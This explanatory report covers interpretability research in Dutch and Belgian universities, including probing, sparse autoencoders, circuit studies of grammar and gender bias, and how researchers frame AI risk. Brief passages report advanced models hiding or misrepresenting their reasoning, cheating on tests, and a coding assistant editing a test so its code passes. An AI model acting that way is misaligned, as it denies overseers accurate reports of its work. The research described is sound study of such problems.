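# How Dutch and Belgian interpretability researchers relate to catastrophic AI risk and alignment

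## The research groups, their methods and the risks in dispute

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings or the influence of its inputs. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Dutch and Belgian interpretability research is based in universities, while the best-known teams elsewhere belong to AI companies. Much of the Dutch and Belgian work grew out of linguistics.

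Both sides study language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Their methods overlap a good deal, but their stated reasons differ. Jaap Jumelet, a postdoctoral researcher at Groningen, centres his research on the question "what do language models really know about language?", according to the programme of *What if… we want to maintain control over AI?*, a public evening in Amsterdam by InDeep, a Dutch research consortium described below. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that its techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they want to solve problems "on the critical path to AGI going well", where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

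The question became more pressing in late 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some sources said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it. Nine days later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cited a related worry as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how networks work to addressing safety problems of the next 6 to 18 months. When models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people learn less from reading the output and have to rely more on methods that examine the model's internals.

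### The groups

Five Dutch universities take part in InDeep. The first five rows of the table list its nine principal investigators, with their subjects as InDeep's *Members* describes them. The last three rows list Belgian groups outside the consortium.

| University | Researchers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) | Willem Zuidema, Tom Lentz, Ashley Burgoyne | Language in brains and networks; intonation; music |
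| Tilburg | Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała | Language learning from speech and images |
| Groningen | Arianna Bisazza | Machine translation; differences between languages |
| VU Amsterdam | Antske Fokkens | Soundness of language tools used in other disciplines |
| Radboud (Nijmegen) | Louis ten Bosch, Iris Hendrickx | Speech recognition; text mining |
| Antwerp | Thomas Dooms, Jose Oramas | Reading computations from a network's weights |
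| Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Ward Gauderis | Models interpretable by design |
| KU Leuven | Miryam de Lhoneux, Wessel Poelman, Robin Kokot | Multilingual language models |

The Dutch researchers on the list work mainly on language and cognition. Zuidema, who leads the consortium, came to neural networks through a long-standing interest in how the brain processes language. Alishahi and Chrupała model how people acquire language, and both helped to organise BlackboxNLP, the first workshop devoted to analysing neural networks for language. None of InDeep's principal investigators comes from the machine learning groups in the University of Amsterdam's Informatics Institute, which is separate from the ILLC. Leonard Bereska, who has presented mechanistic interpretability as a contribution to AI safety, worked there.

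The Belgian groups are smaller and have less in common. Dooms and Oramas wrote *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) with Pearce and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Gauderis works in a computational creativity lab in Brussels. On the *people* page of a website shared with Dooms, Gauderis describes an interest in how a model's explicit structure interacts with the behaviour that emerges in training.

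KU Leuven has work that closely resembles InDeep's. De Lhoneux directs its multilingual language technology lab, LAGoM NLP, where Poelman is a doctoral student, and Poelman and Kokot have examined how a multilingual model represents questions. The evidence for a research group at Ghent is much weaker. Karel D'Oosterlinck, who worked on *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), held a doctoral fellowship from Ghent University, but one fellowship from four years ago is not enough to establish that a group exists there. The paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known early agenda for AI safety, but a citation is weak evidence of why the researchers did the work.

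### InDeep

The consortium's full title is "Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound". According to InDeep, NWO, the Dutch national research funder, provided 2 million euros and the partners added contributions in kind. The University of Groningen's award notice, *NWA-ORC awards 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* (2020), gives a slightly lower figure. The project was due to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026, but VU Amsterdam lists it as active until 31 August 2027, so at least part of it seems to have been extended.

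Its partners are mostly firms that use language, speech or music technology. They include the telecoms company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the recruitment software company Textkernel and Chordify, which works out the chords of songs. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, also takes part, as do two public institutions, Waag, which studies technology and society, and muZIEum, a museum about living with a visual impairment. The award notice also lists Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available AI models.

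InDeep sorts its applications by what an explanation is for. In "justification" tasks, interpretability techniques should give users meaningful feedback on a result, for example when a lawyer or doctor searching a large collection of documents wants to know why the system picked one of them. VU Amsterdam's version adds fraud detection in large collections of emails. "Augmentation" tasks use the same techniques to improve the system's performance with knowledge from outside deep learning, for example in machine translation and music recommendation. "Interaction" tasks let users influence the system themselves, for instance to adapt speech recognition to an accent it handles badly. According to Radboud University's *InDeep*, the project's core question is which kinds of application need which analysis techniques.

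The motives are clearest in VU Amsterdam's description, where the questions are how to ensure reliability, avoid undesirable biases and give insight into how a system reaches an outcome. Neither that description nor those of the other universities mentions loss of control over AI or human extinction. The omission is weak evidence of the researchers' views on those risks, because the money came from a 2019 funding round, three years before ChatGPT. The round also required researchers to work with outside organisations, whose problems were translation, search and speech.

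People in the consortium discuss what their work is for. Gabriele Sarti, its first doctoral student to finish, defended a dissertation on "actionable" interpretability for machine translation in December 2025. According to InDeep's *Events*, Ivan Titov of the universities of Amsterdam and Edinburgh gave a talk at the workshop before the defence called "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability".

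### How the methods work

The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can serve as an example for all of them. Given the words up to "cabinet", a language model should assign "are" a higher probability than "is", because the verb must agree with "keys" even though the nearest noun is singular. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which its layers rewrite one after another. Researchers call these lists activations.

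A probe is a small classifier that tests whether the activations contain a piece of information. For example, a researcher can collect activations from many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Zuidema and students in Amsterdam introduced an early version in 2016 and called it "diagnostic classification".

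A high score can mislead, because a probe may pick up accidents of its training data. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, therefore trained each probe again on shuffled labels and calculated its selectivity:

selectivity = (accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels) / accuracy with shuffled labels

Their probes classified questions in seven languages as either yes/no questions or "who" and "what" questions. In English the best probe was right 97.3% of the time with a selectivity of 0.95, meaning it did nearly twice as well as its shuffled control. In Arabic the best probe was right 85.7% of the time, with a selectivity of 0.20, and did worse than a statistical model that used only weighted counts of word fragments (97.4%). Arabic marks yes/no questions with a particle, which those counts are enough to detect.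 Even the English result shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

Input attribution scores each input word by its influence on the output. The researcher might blank out "keys" and measure how far the probability of "are" falls, or calculate how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Sarti, Bisazza and others built open-source software for this, and Jonathan Kamp at VU Amsterdam studies such scores together with the words that people regard as explanations. The two can differ, and a reader will accept an explanation that highlights "keys" whether or not the model relied on that word. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and it can conflict with making the explanation easy for people to follow. InDeep's speakers discussed this trade-off in a masterclass at Deloitte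 in December 2025.

Ablation means switching off part of the network and checking whether the model still predicts "are". If it now predicts "is", that part mattered. If nothing changes, either the part was irrelevant or another part can do the same job.

Repeated experiments of this kind can isolate a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out a given task. In the keys example, an imaginary circuit might have one component that detects a plural noun, another that carries this information to the word "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction, and a third that raises the score of "are". Anyone who claims to have found such a circuit should be able to switch off most of the rest of the network and still get "are". Researchers call the search for such components and computations mechanistic interpretability.

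The search runs into an awkward fact about networks. A model represents more features (patterns that a person can interpret, such as "plural subject") than its activations have dimensions, so it stores them on top of one another, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A single artificial neuron then responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to pull them apart. It takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list z, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

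z = σ(xW + b)  and  x̂ = zV + c

Training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c so that the rebuilt x̂ comes close to x. The function σ keeps most entries of z at zero, which prevents the network from just copying its input and forces it to find recurring patterns. For example, one entry of z might rise whenever the subject of a sentence is plural.

The entries come without labels. Researchers usually collect the texts in which an entry is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) criticise this procedure as correlational. They added an ablation. For features that seemed to promote a particular word, they set only that feature's entry in z to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the word. The change was larger than when they removed a control feature of equal strength in 88% to 100%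 of comparisons. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the layer and the model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is a strong result for the features they chose, but in the two Gemma models they examined, only about a quarter of all features were tied to a coherent group of words, by thresholds that Liu and Deng set themselves.

Researchers at Anthropic have since tried to skip the labelling step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. For "the keys", the description might mention a plural subject and an upcoming verb. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked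 its case studies with other methods.

The same procedures can serve different purposes. A probe for plural subjects and a probe for whether a model represents its input as a likely test differ only in the labels on the training examples.

### The risks in dispute

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Part of the worry is that a misaligned system can be highly competent. Mills describes models that are trained with rewards for passing tests and, as they improve, also get better at cheating on them.

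Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, including loss of human control. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover from it.

Other harms don't require such scale. A speech recogniser is biased if it makes more mistakes with a West Flemish accent than with a newsreader's, and a translation system is unreliable if it drops a "not" from a medicine leaflet. Asking what the system was aiming at doesn't help much in either case. Misuse is different because the system may do exactly what its user wants, such as helping them commit fraud.

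These categories overlap because some describe the size of a harm and others its cause. Misuse becomes catastrophic if the user is building a weapon that can kill millions. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a coding assistant edits a test so that its program passes. A researcher can therefore work on alignment without thinking that extinction is likely, or work on bias and privately fear extinction.

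The word "control" has two meanings here. Mills's sources describe models as hard to control, meaning that engineers cannot reliably contain them. InDeep planned its evening on "control over AI", scheduled for 9 October 2026, around how citizens can regain a sense of control over the technology, with sessions on regulation, Europe's dependence on the United States and China, copyright and work.

Researchers frame the purpose of interpretability in three ways. In the linguistic framing, they study models to learn about language, or about what a machine can know of it. In the present-harms framing, they put the people who use today's systems or are affected by them first, and seek explanations that expose errors and bias. In the catastrophic-risk framing, they value interpretability as protection against AI that could escape human control. One person can hold all three views, and some work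 fits more than one. In October 2025, Angela van Sprang of the ILLC presented models that make decisions using concepts people can read, as tools for better oversight of AI. Such oversight could help a patient with a doubtful diagnosis or a laboratory with a deceptive model.

How a researcher frames AI risk can be judged only from their statements about it, and there are fewer of these than one might expect. A linguist who has never written about extinction has not denied the risk, and an engineer has not endorsed everything on Anthropic's website by working there.

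## The case for studying language models as objects of linguistics

Several Amsterdam researchers have explained why they study language models, mostly in their dissertations. Dieuwke Hupkes, a former doctoral student of Zuidema's, started in 2015, when the networks she used still interested mainly cognitive scientists. In her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), she says her main motivation was "my interest in the structure of language", along with curiosity about how human brains represent it. In the abstract, she asks whether the success of neural networks makes them useful for explaining how people process language. A testimonial on ILLC's *Dieuwke Hupkes* page also mentions her hope that what she learned about language would help improve computer models of it.

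Jaap Jumelet gives a similar account in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). He notes that others want interpretability to check that a model is fair or trustworthy, but says his own need for it comes "mainly from an analytical perspective". He wants to know what a model has learned about a grammatical phenomenon, which requires tools that translate its numbers into terms people can read. In the acknowledgements he complains that commercial interests seem to drive progress in AI more than any effort to develop and use it ethically and fairly.

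Michael Hanna, a doctoral student at the ILLC, writes in his *Fellowship Proposal* that interpretability should help developers find weaknesses, help users build trust, and allow "scientists to learn about human language from models". He calls linguistics "my own field of interest".

The senior researchers' published profiles mostly describe what they study without giving their reasons. Bisazza's comes closest to giving a purpose. According to InDeep, she looks for the built-in limits of current language models and wants to design methods that can handle the variety of the world's languages, a goal closer to engineering than to linguistic theory.

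The reasons researchers give also change with the audience. In 2024 Alishahi, Zuidema, Jumelet, Hanna and Hosein Mohebbi of Tilburg taught a tutorial at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. Their proposal, *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (2024), argues that general-purpose methods give conflicting results on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and that methods designed for transformers are more promising. It doesn't base this case on linguistics or safety. The presenters expected some of their audience to want help with monitoring training or making models smaller.

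### Hypotheses that can fail

The best argument for starting from linguistics is that researchers then know in advance what a correct explanation should look like. Explanations of networks are hard to check because, as Jumelet points out, nobody would need one if the network's workings were already known. Grammar partly solves this problem, because researchers can derive a prediction from a linguistic theory and test whether it holds for the model. Zuidema's group, CLC Lab, states this reason on its website, where it describes Jumelet's research as guided by hypotheses derived from linguistics.

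Probing works best with artificial languages, whose rules are completely known. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained networks on arithmetic written out in words, such as "five minus (two plus three)". A network could either work out the part in brackets separately while holding the "five" in memory, or keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number. After the word "two", the first strategy has 2 as its current value and the second has 3. The researchers probed the activations for both sets of values and found that the running total fitted better.

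No one has a complete set of rules for Dutch or English. Jumelet asks whether a method that gives faithful explanations in a toy language will also do so in a natural one, and leaves the question open.

Speakers' judgements are the nearest thing a natural language has to an answer key. According to *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, they are the main empirical test in generative linguistics, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. Linguists often ask speakers to choose between two sentences that differ in a single respect, called a minimal pair. Researchers can give a language model the same test, and it passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The English benchmark *BLiMP* (2019) has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples each, generated from templates that linguists wrote. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*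 (2023) criticises the generated sentences as structurally monotonous and often implausible in meaning.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues (2025) made a Dutch counterpart, BLiMP-NL, with 84 types of pair. A pair like this could contrast "De sleutels van de kast liggen op tafel" ("The keys to the cabinet are on the table") with the same sentence using the singular verb "ligt". The smaller release has 756 pairs with human ratings, an average of nine pairs per type. Native speakers rated the sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale, so the ratings show how much better they found one sentence of a pair than the other.

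*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses those ratings to test whether language models could replace the human judges. Three large models vetted the Dutch pairs and flagged 50 that the human ratings supported. Ten other language models scored 13.4 percentage points lower on these than on the supported pairs that the vetting accepted, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 21.1 points. Models used as judges therefore tend to reject sound but difficult pairs. The practical effect in Dutch was small, because average accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points between vetting by models and vetting by people.

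A minimal pair tests only what a model does. A model that picks "liggen" may have identified the subject, or it may have learned that "sleutels" and "liggen" often occur together.

### What models can say about people

Hupkes, Jumelet and Hanna all say they hope models will teach us about human language. The strongest support in Jumelet's dissertation comes from an experiment that nobody could run on children. He and his colleagues removed particular constructions from the training text and then tested models on them. Models that had never seen a subject with a prepositional phrase attached, such as "the keys to the cabinet", could still predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Linguists have long argued about whether children hear enough language to work out its grammar or must be born with part of it. The experiment shows that one kind of learner can acquire a rule from indirect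 evidence, though it doesn't settle what children do.

Jumelet's work on adjective order suggests the opposite. English speakers say "big red car" and rarely "red big car". The models' preferences for adjective order followed largely from word combinations in their training data, and the models generalised poorly beyond it. Jumelet says he cannot yet reconcile the two findings.

Researchers can also use models to work out what to look for in people. Jumelet cites Lakretz and colleagues (2021), who studied how models handle complicated agreement patterns, used the results to predict how people would handle them, and confirmed the predictions in human experiments. A confirmed prediction is better evidence than a resemblance found afterwards, because the prediction could have failed.

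Evidence from the brain is more mixed. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) reports that how unexpected a word is to even a simple language model reliably predicts the brain's response to it, including the N400, an electrical signal that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word. But such models capture mainly which words tend to follow which. In *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), Abnar, Beinborn, Zuidema and colleagues compared language models with brain scans of people reading a story. They found signs of shallow language processing in the scans, but no evidence of the deeper kind that combines information across several sentences.

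Another difficulty is that today's models train on far more text than any child hears. Some researchers therefore train small models on about as much text as a child hears. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, found that such models learn grammar better from books than from the other material it tried.

### Training and the BlackboxNLP workshops

A less flattering explanation is that these researchers ask linguistic questions because they were trained in linguistics. This is an inference, since none of them gives that reason in the statements quoted above, but their biographies offer some support for it. Hanna's first degree was in computer science and linguistics, followed by study in cognitive science. Jumelet traces his fascination with the structure of language to an AI degree in Utrecht that taught formal theories of syntax and meaning. He later took a course in Amsterdam in which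 Hupkes discussed a paper on subject-verb agreement, and he began to work with her.

Hupkes doesn't fit the pattern. She trained first as a physicist and could barely program when she took her first courses in language processing, but by her own account she had been interested in language since childhood. Even when training does explain a researcher's choice of subject, it has no bearing on whether the choice was a good one.

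Researchers with these interests got a meeting place in 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels. "NLP" stands for natural language processing, the field that builds software for language. Alishahi and Chrupała, both at Tilburg, wrote the report on the workshop with Tal Linzen, a US-based researcher whose work on agreement was the subject of the paper Hupkes had taught. According to InDeep, Alishahi helped to organise the 2018 workshop and Chrupała the first three.

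Tilburg was a natural place for the workshop to start because Alishahi and Chrupała had already published analyses of networks that learn language from speech and images. One of Alishahi's interpretability papers won a best-paper award in 2017. They were building models of human language learning and needed to know what those models had learned. A scientific motive for the workshop is therefore likely, though their publications alone cannot prove it.

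The workshop also helped develop a new generation of researchers. Jumelet's first work with Hupkes appeared there in 2018. He recalls that interpretability was a small niche then and that the models were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT. By 2023 he and Mohebbi were among the organisers.

### A sentence with two readings

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" shows what a linguistic question can reveal about a network. If a comma follows, the bill is what the politician signed. If "was" follows, as in "After the politician signed the bill was law", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause and what the politician signed is unstated. Psychologists of language call sentences like this garden path sentences, because readers start with one reading and have to abandon it. They disagree about whether people consider one reading at a time or several, and about whether readers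 who chose wrongly repair their first analysis or start again.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked the same question about two language models, Pythia with 70 million parameters and Gemma 2 with about 2 billion. They used 24 sentences of this type and compared the probabilities of a comma and "was". With "signed", both models gave the comma the higher probability. As a check, Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or with "arrived", which cannot take one, and the probabilities moved in the expected directions.

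To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders that split the activations of each part of Pythia into 32,768 features. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the comma:

effect ≈ a × (∂m/∂a)

Here a is the feature's activation and m is the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was". The second term is the slope, or how fast m changes as a changes. Multiplying a by the slope estimates how much m would change if the feature were switched off. The researchers averaged the slope over several levels of activation to make the estimate more accurate. For this type of sentence, 65 features passed their threshold. The researchers labelled them all by hand because language models were poor at labelling grammatical features.

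Most features in the early layers respond to a single word, such as "the". Features that respond to grammar appear in later layers. Some are active on the objects of verbs and make a comma more likely, while others are active on subjects and make "was" more likely. One marks places where a subordinate clause could end. That place is "bill" on the first reading and "signed" on the second.

The feature labels could still be wrong, so Hanna and Mueller tested them by changing the features' values. At the word "bill", they switched the object features off and set the subject features to a high value. They also moved the end of the clause by switching the features for it on at "signed" and off at "bill". After these changes, Pythia favoured "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The result held on 7,952 further sentences of the same type.

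The reverse experiment used sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where both models favour "was" from the start. It worked clearly in Pythia. In Gemma, the intervention raised the probability of the other reading's continuation only from 0.0005% to 0.4%. That exceeded the probability of "was", which had collapsed, but most of the probability had probably gone to words that fit neither reading.

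These models represented both readings of the sentence at once. Features for each reading were active, and a separate probe for sentence structure also gave each some probability. The researchers themselves note that this doesn't mean the models register the sentence as ambiguous.

The last experiment found a difference between the models and people. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Pythia couldn't answer such questions. Gemma was right 70.9% of the time on sentences of the "politician" type and 83.3% on the "guitarist" type, but the features behind its answers overlapped with those it had used while reading the sentence by only 0.2% and 0% respectively. The most influential ones simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some were active on phrases such as "Of course".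 A psychologist who saw only the correct answers might have concluded that Gemma had reanalysed the sentence.

The interventions are strong evidence that these models use something corresponding to notions such as "subject" and "object", but they are far from a full explanation. A complete circuit would reproduce the whole model's preference, giving a faithfulness of 1. The 65 features scored 3.48, so they exaggerated the preference more than threefold, probably because the set lacked important features that counteract it. For the "guitarist" sentences the score was 0.20. Coming close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

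### Grammar and reasoning in one network

Some neuroscientists hold that a network of regions in the human brain serves language and little else, although others dispute this. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) built on the idea of a separate language network to distinguish formal ability, getting the words and grammar right, from functional ability, using language to do things. Functional ability requires reasoning, knowledge of the world or keeping track of a situation. They suggested that language models might reason better if the two abilities were as separate in models as in the brain.

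Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether such a separation had already emerged. They chose five formal tasks, including verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional ones, including naming a country's capital and remembering which box holds an apple. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters they searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered input, for example one with "key" instead of "keys", and calculated:

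faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on altered input) / (full model's score − score on altered input)

The circuits were small. The one for verb agreement used 0.71% of the model's connections on average. The researchers then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another. The table gives the median results.

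| Tasks compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The model has no distinct language region when measured by the overlap between circuits. Circuits for formal tasks share barely more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. The result was similar when the researchers added arithmetic and repeating random symbols, which involve no language, so the overlap isn't simply due to posing the functional tasks in words. Much of the overlap consists of components that every task used, and these span all layers of the model.

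Cross-task faithfulness gives some support to a division between formal and functional tasks. Formal circuits do better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the formal tasks formed their own group when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them. The pattern was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. But a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another (the median is 0.11), so formal tasks rely on related mechanisms at best, far from a single faculty of grammar.

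Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, but they acknowledge that overlap is closer to how brain researchers found the language network. They also warn that ten tasks are few and that a threshold other than 85% might change the results. The study is a reason for caution about using models to learn about people, because a model and a brain can both produce grammatical sentences even if they divide the processing among their parts differently.

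### Is grammar too narrow?

Language models now write software and carry out long tasks as agents, and people worry about deception and loss of control. A critic may see research on verb agreement as irrelevant to these worries, because knowing how a model tells subjects from objects won't show whether it will follow its instructions.

The objection has little force against Hupkes's or Jumelet's stated purpose. Wanting to understand language is reason enough to study grammar, and a model that can also book flights is no worse as evidence about grammar. The objection matters when people present such work as a contribution to safety.

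The best argument for studying grammar in language models is that it is a good place to test interpretability tools. Linguists can define "subject" and write a thousand sentences that differ only in their subject, which nobody can do for "deceptive plan". If 65 carefully labelled features give an incomplete account of how a very small model processes a six-word fragment, claims to have explained an agent's motives deserve at least as much scrutiny. Researchers also apply these tools beyond grammar. Hanna proposed using circuits of features to examine whether models plan and how they produce written reasoning that doesn't match what they compute. He has since co-written a paper on planning, accepted in January 2026, with Emmanuel Ameisen, who had supervised him during a fellowship at Anthropic.

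OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which the company set up to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, gave Hanna a grant that supported both the garden path study and the comparison of formal and functional tasks. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk was therefore willing to pay for a researcher who does this work. That doesn't mean Hanna shares the concern, and the reasons he gives in the proposal are about weaknesses, trust and language.

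The formal and functional study also shows a limit to this reply. Circuits for grammar were almost useless on functional tasks, so findings about grammar will not explain how a model reasons, let alone how it acts over several hours. The method carries over, but researchers need to test each new use of it.

How a network handles grammar can also lead to more everyday harms. In part of her concluding chapter, Hupkes discusses the societal impact of interpretability, using the example of how a network decides which person a pronoun refers to. This is an ordinary question of grammar, but the network can cause harm if it falls back on a default gender.

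## The case for putting present users and present harms first

In Hupkes's example, translation software falls back on a default gender and refers to a female surgeon as a man. Someone can notice that error and complain. One argument for starting from such cases is that people whom AI already affects have a claim to help that doesn't depend on any forecast. Another is that they can show whether an explanation was useful to them, which nobody can test for a disaster that hasn't happened.

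### Zuidema's public statements

Zuidema made parts of this case in a University of Amsterdam interview published on 2 January 2024, *How do you humanise talking machines (but without the bad parts)?*, where he called for a measured discussion of language models. He thought it pointless to play them down or dismiss them as plagiarism, since students, scientists and programmers were using them anyway. He wanted people to ask which jobs would change and what would happen to copywriters' self-worth.

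He also hoped the government would pass a law setting safety requirements for the use of language models, but he didn't specify them. The interview deals with invented facts, stereotypes and hateful language, so by "safety" he probably meant protection from those more than from loss of control over AI.

Zuidema presented interpretability as a route to more reliable models. He said invented facts and stereotypes are hard to combat because nobody knows what a model's numbers mean. His group had built detectors for particular kinds of information, including one for how a model represents the difference between "The trains are running" and "The trains are not running". Understanding this might let researchers step in when a model reasons wrongly. The group had so far taken what he called "baby steps", working out how models solve only very simple logic puzzles.

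In a 2025 reply on the social network Bluesky, Zuidema welcomed the absence of "existential threat concerns" from an essay. He was apparently responding to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had written about AI that seems conscious. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Suleyman worries most that people will believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about 'AI psychosis'*, contrasted this worry with doomsday scenarios.

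Zuidema's wording comes from a copy on another website, so its context is uncertain. Even if the context were confirmed, the remark would be weak evidence of his views. It could mean that he thinks the threat is remote or a distraction from other harms, or just that he liked an essay that kept to its subject.

His later talks don't settle the matter. According to InDeep, he spoke about the black-box problem in October 2025 and led a panel on responsible innovation and uncertain technological futures. That December he spoke about making explanations faithful and comprehensible, and about time-series forecasting models. The published descriptions mention neither extinction nor loss of control.

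### Finding and changing a stereotype

Rochelle Choenni, then a doctoral student at the ILLC, described her work on stereotypes in the same interview. She used three search engines to collect more than 2,000 English stereotypes about professions, age groups, countries of origin and other categories. She then trained a language model further on news articles. Its stereotype of a police officer became more positive after training on articles from Fox News and more negative after training on articles from *The New Yorker*.

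Choenni distinguishes stereotypes in the training data from bias in a model's behaviour. She considers only the biased behaviour a problem, and she doesn't think removing every stereotype from the data is realistic. If she is right, researchers need to know which parts of a model turn a stored association into biased text.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the parts of a language model responsible for gender bias. The team included Zuidema, Hanna and Oskar van der Wal, also of the ILLC. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". The researchers used 5,083 sentences of this kind, built from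 299 professions and 17 templates.

They paired each sentence with one that pulls the other way, such as "The man said that" for the nurse. They ran the model on both, took one head's output from the "man" sentence and inserted it into the run on the "nurse" sentence. If "he" then became more likely, the head was passing on gender information. They measured the effect as follows:

b = probability of the unstereotypical pronoun / probability of the stereotypical pronoun

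effect = average of (b after the swap / b before the swap − 1)

Suppose the model gives "she" 60% and "he" 20% after "nurse", so b is one third. If a swap changes these to 50% and 25%, b rises to one half and the effect is 0.5.

The team compared three ways of choosing the important heads. Causal mediation analysis scores each head separately, and the team took the ten with the largest effects. This is simple but ignores heads that matter only in combination. Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between components and deletes those that make almost no difference, which takes far more computing. The team's own method, DiffMask+, learns a setting m between 0 and 1 for all heads together:

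head's new output = (1 − m) × original output + m × output from the paired sentence

Training adjusts the settings to change the pronoun as much as possible. It also penalises using many heads or changing the model's other predictions.

All three methods identified five heads in common, and most of the heads they identified were in the last layers. The agreement is reassuring, but all three methods used the same sentences, and an earlier study that used other sentences had found the important heads in the middle layers.

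The researchers then retrained only the chosen heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The first three score columns in the table show how often the model preferred the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no preference. CrowS-Pairs covers gender stereotypes broadly, WinoBias covers stereotypes about occupations, and Professions is the set the team had used to find the heads. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

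| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

The CrowS-Pairs result is the best evidence that knowing where to intervene helped. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads removed about a third of the model's excess preference for stereotypes, while retraining random heads or the whole model removed none. On the other two tests, retraining the last four attention layers worked at least as well as retraining the DiffMask+ heads and harmed the model's general ability less. On WinoBias, even retraining random heads worked slightly better than retraining the DiffMask+ heads.

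Retraining ten attention heads raised perplexity by about 17%, compared with 44% for retraining the whole model. Perplexity rose about as much when the ten heads were picked at random, so the smaller increase came from changing less of the model. After retraining, GPT-2 still gave the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability in 81% of the Professions sentences.

Chintam and colleagues suspect that the tests capture different kinds of bias, which may be located in different components. Van der Wal and Zuidema had already co-written a paper on bias with the phrase "a crisis of measurement" in its title. Until researchers agree on what a bias score should measure, they can't say with confidence that they have made a model fairer.

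### Actionable interpretability

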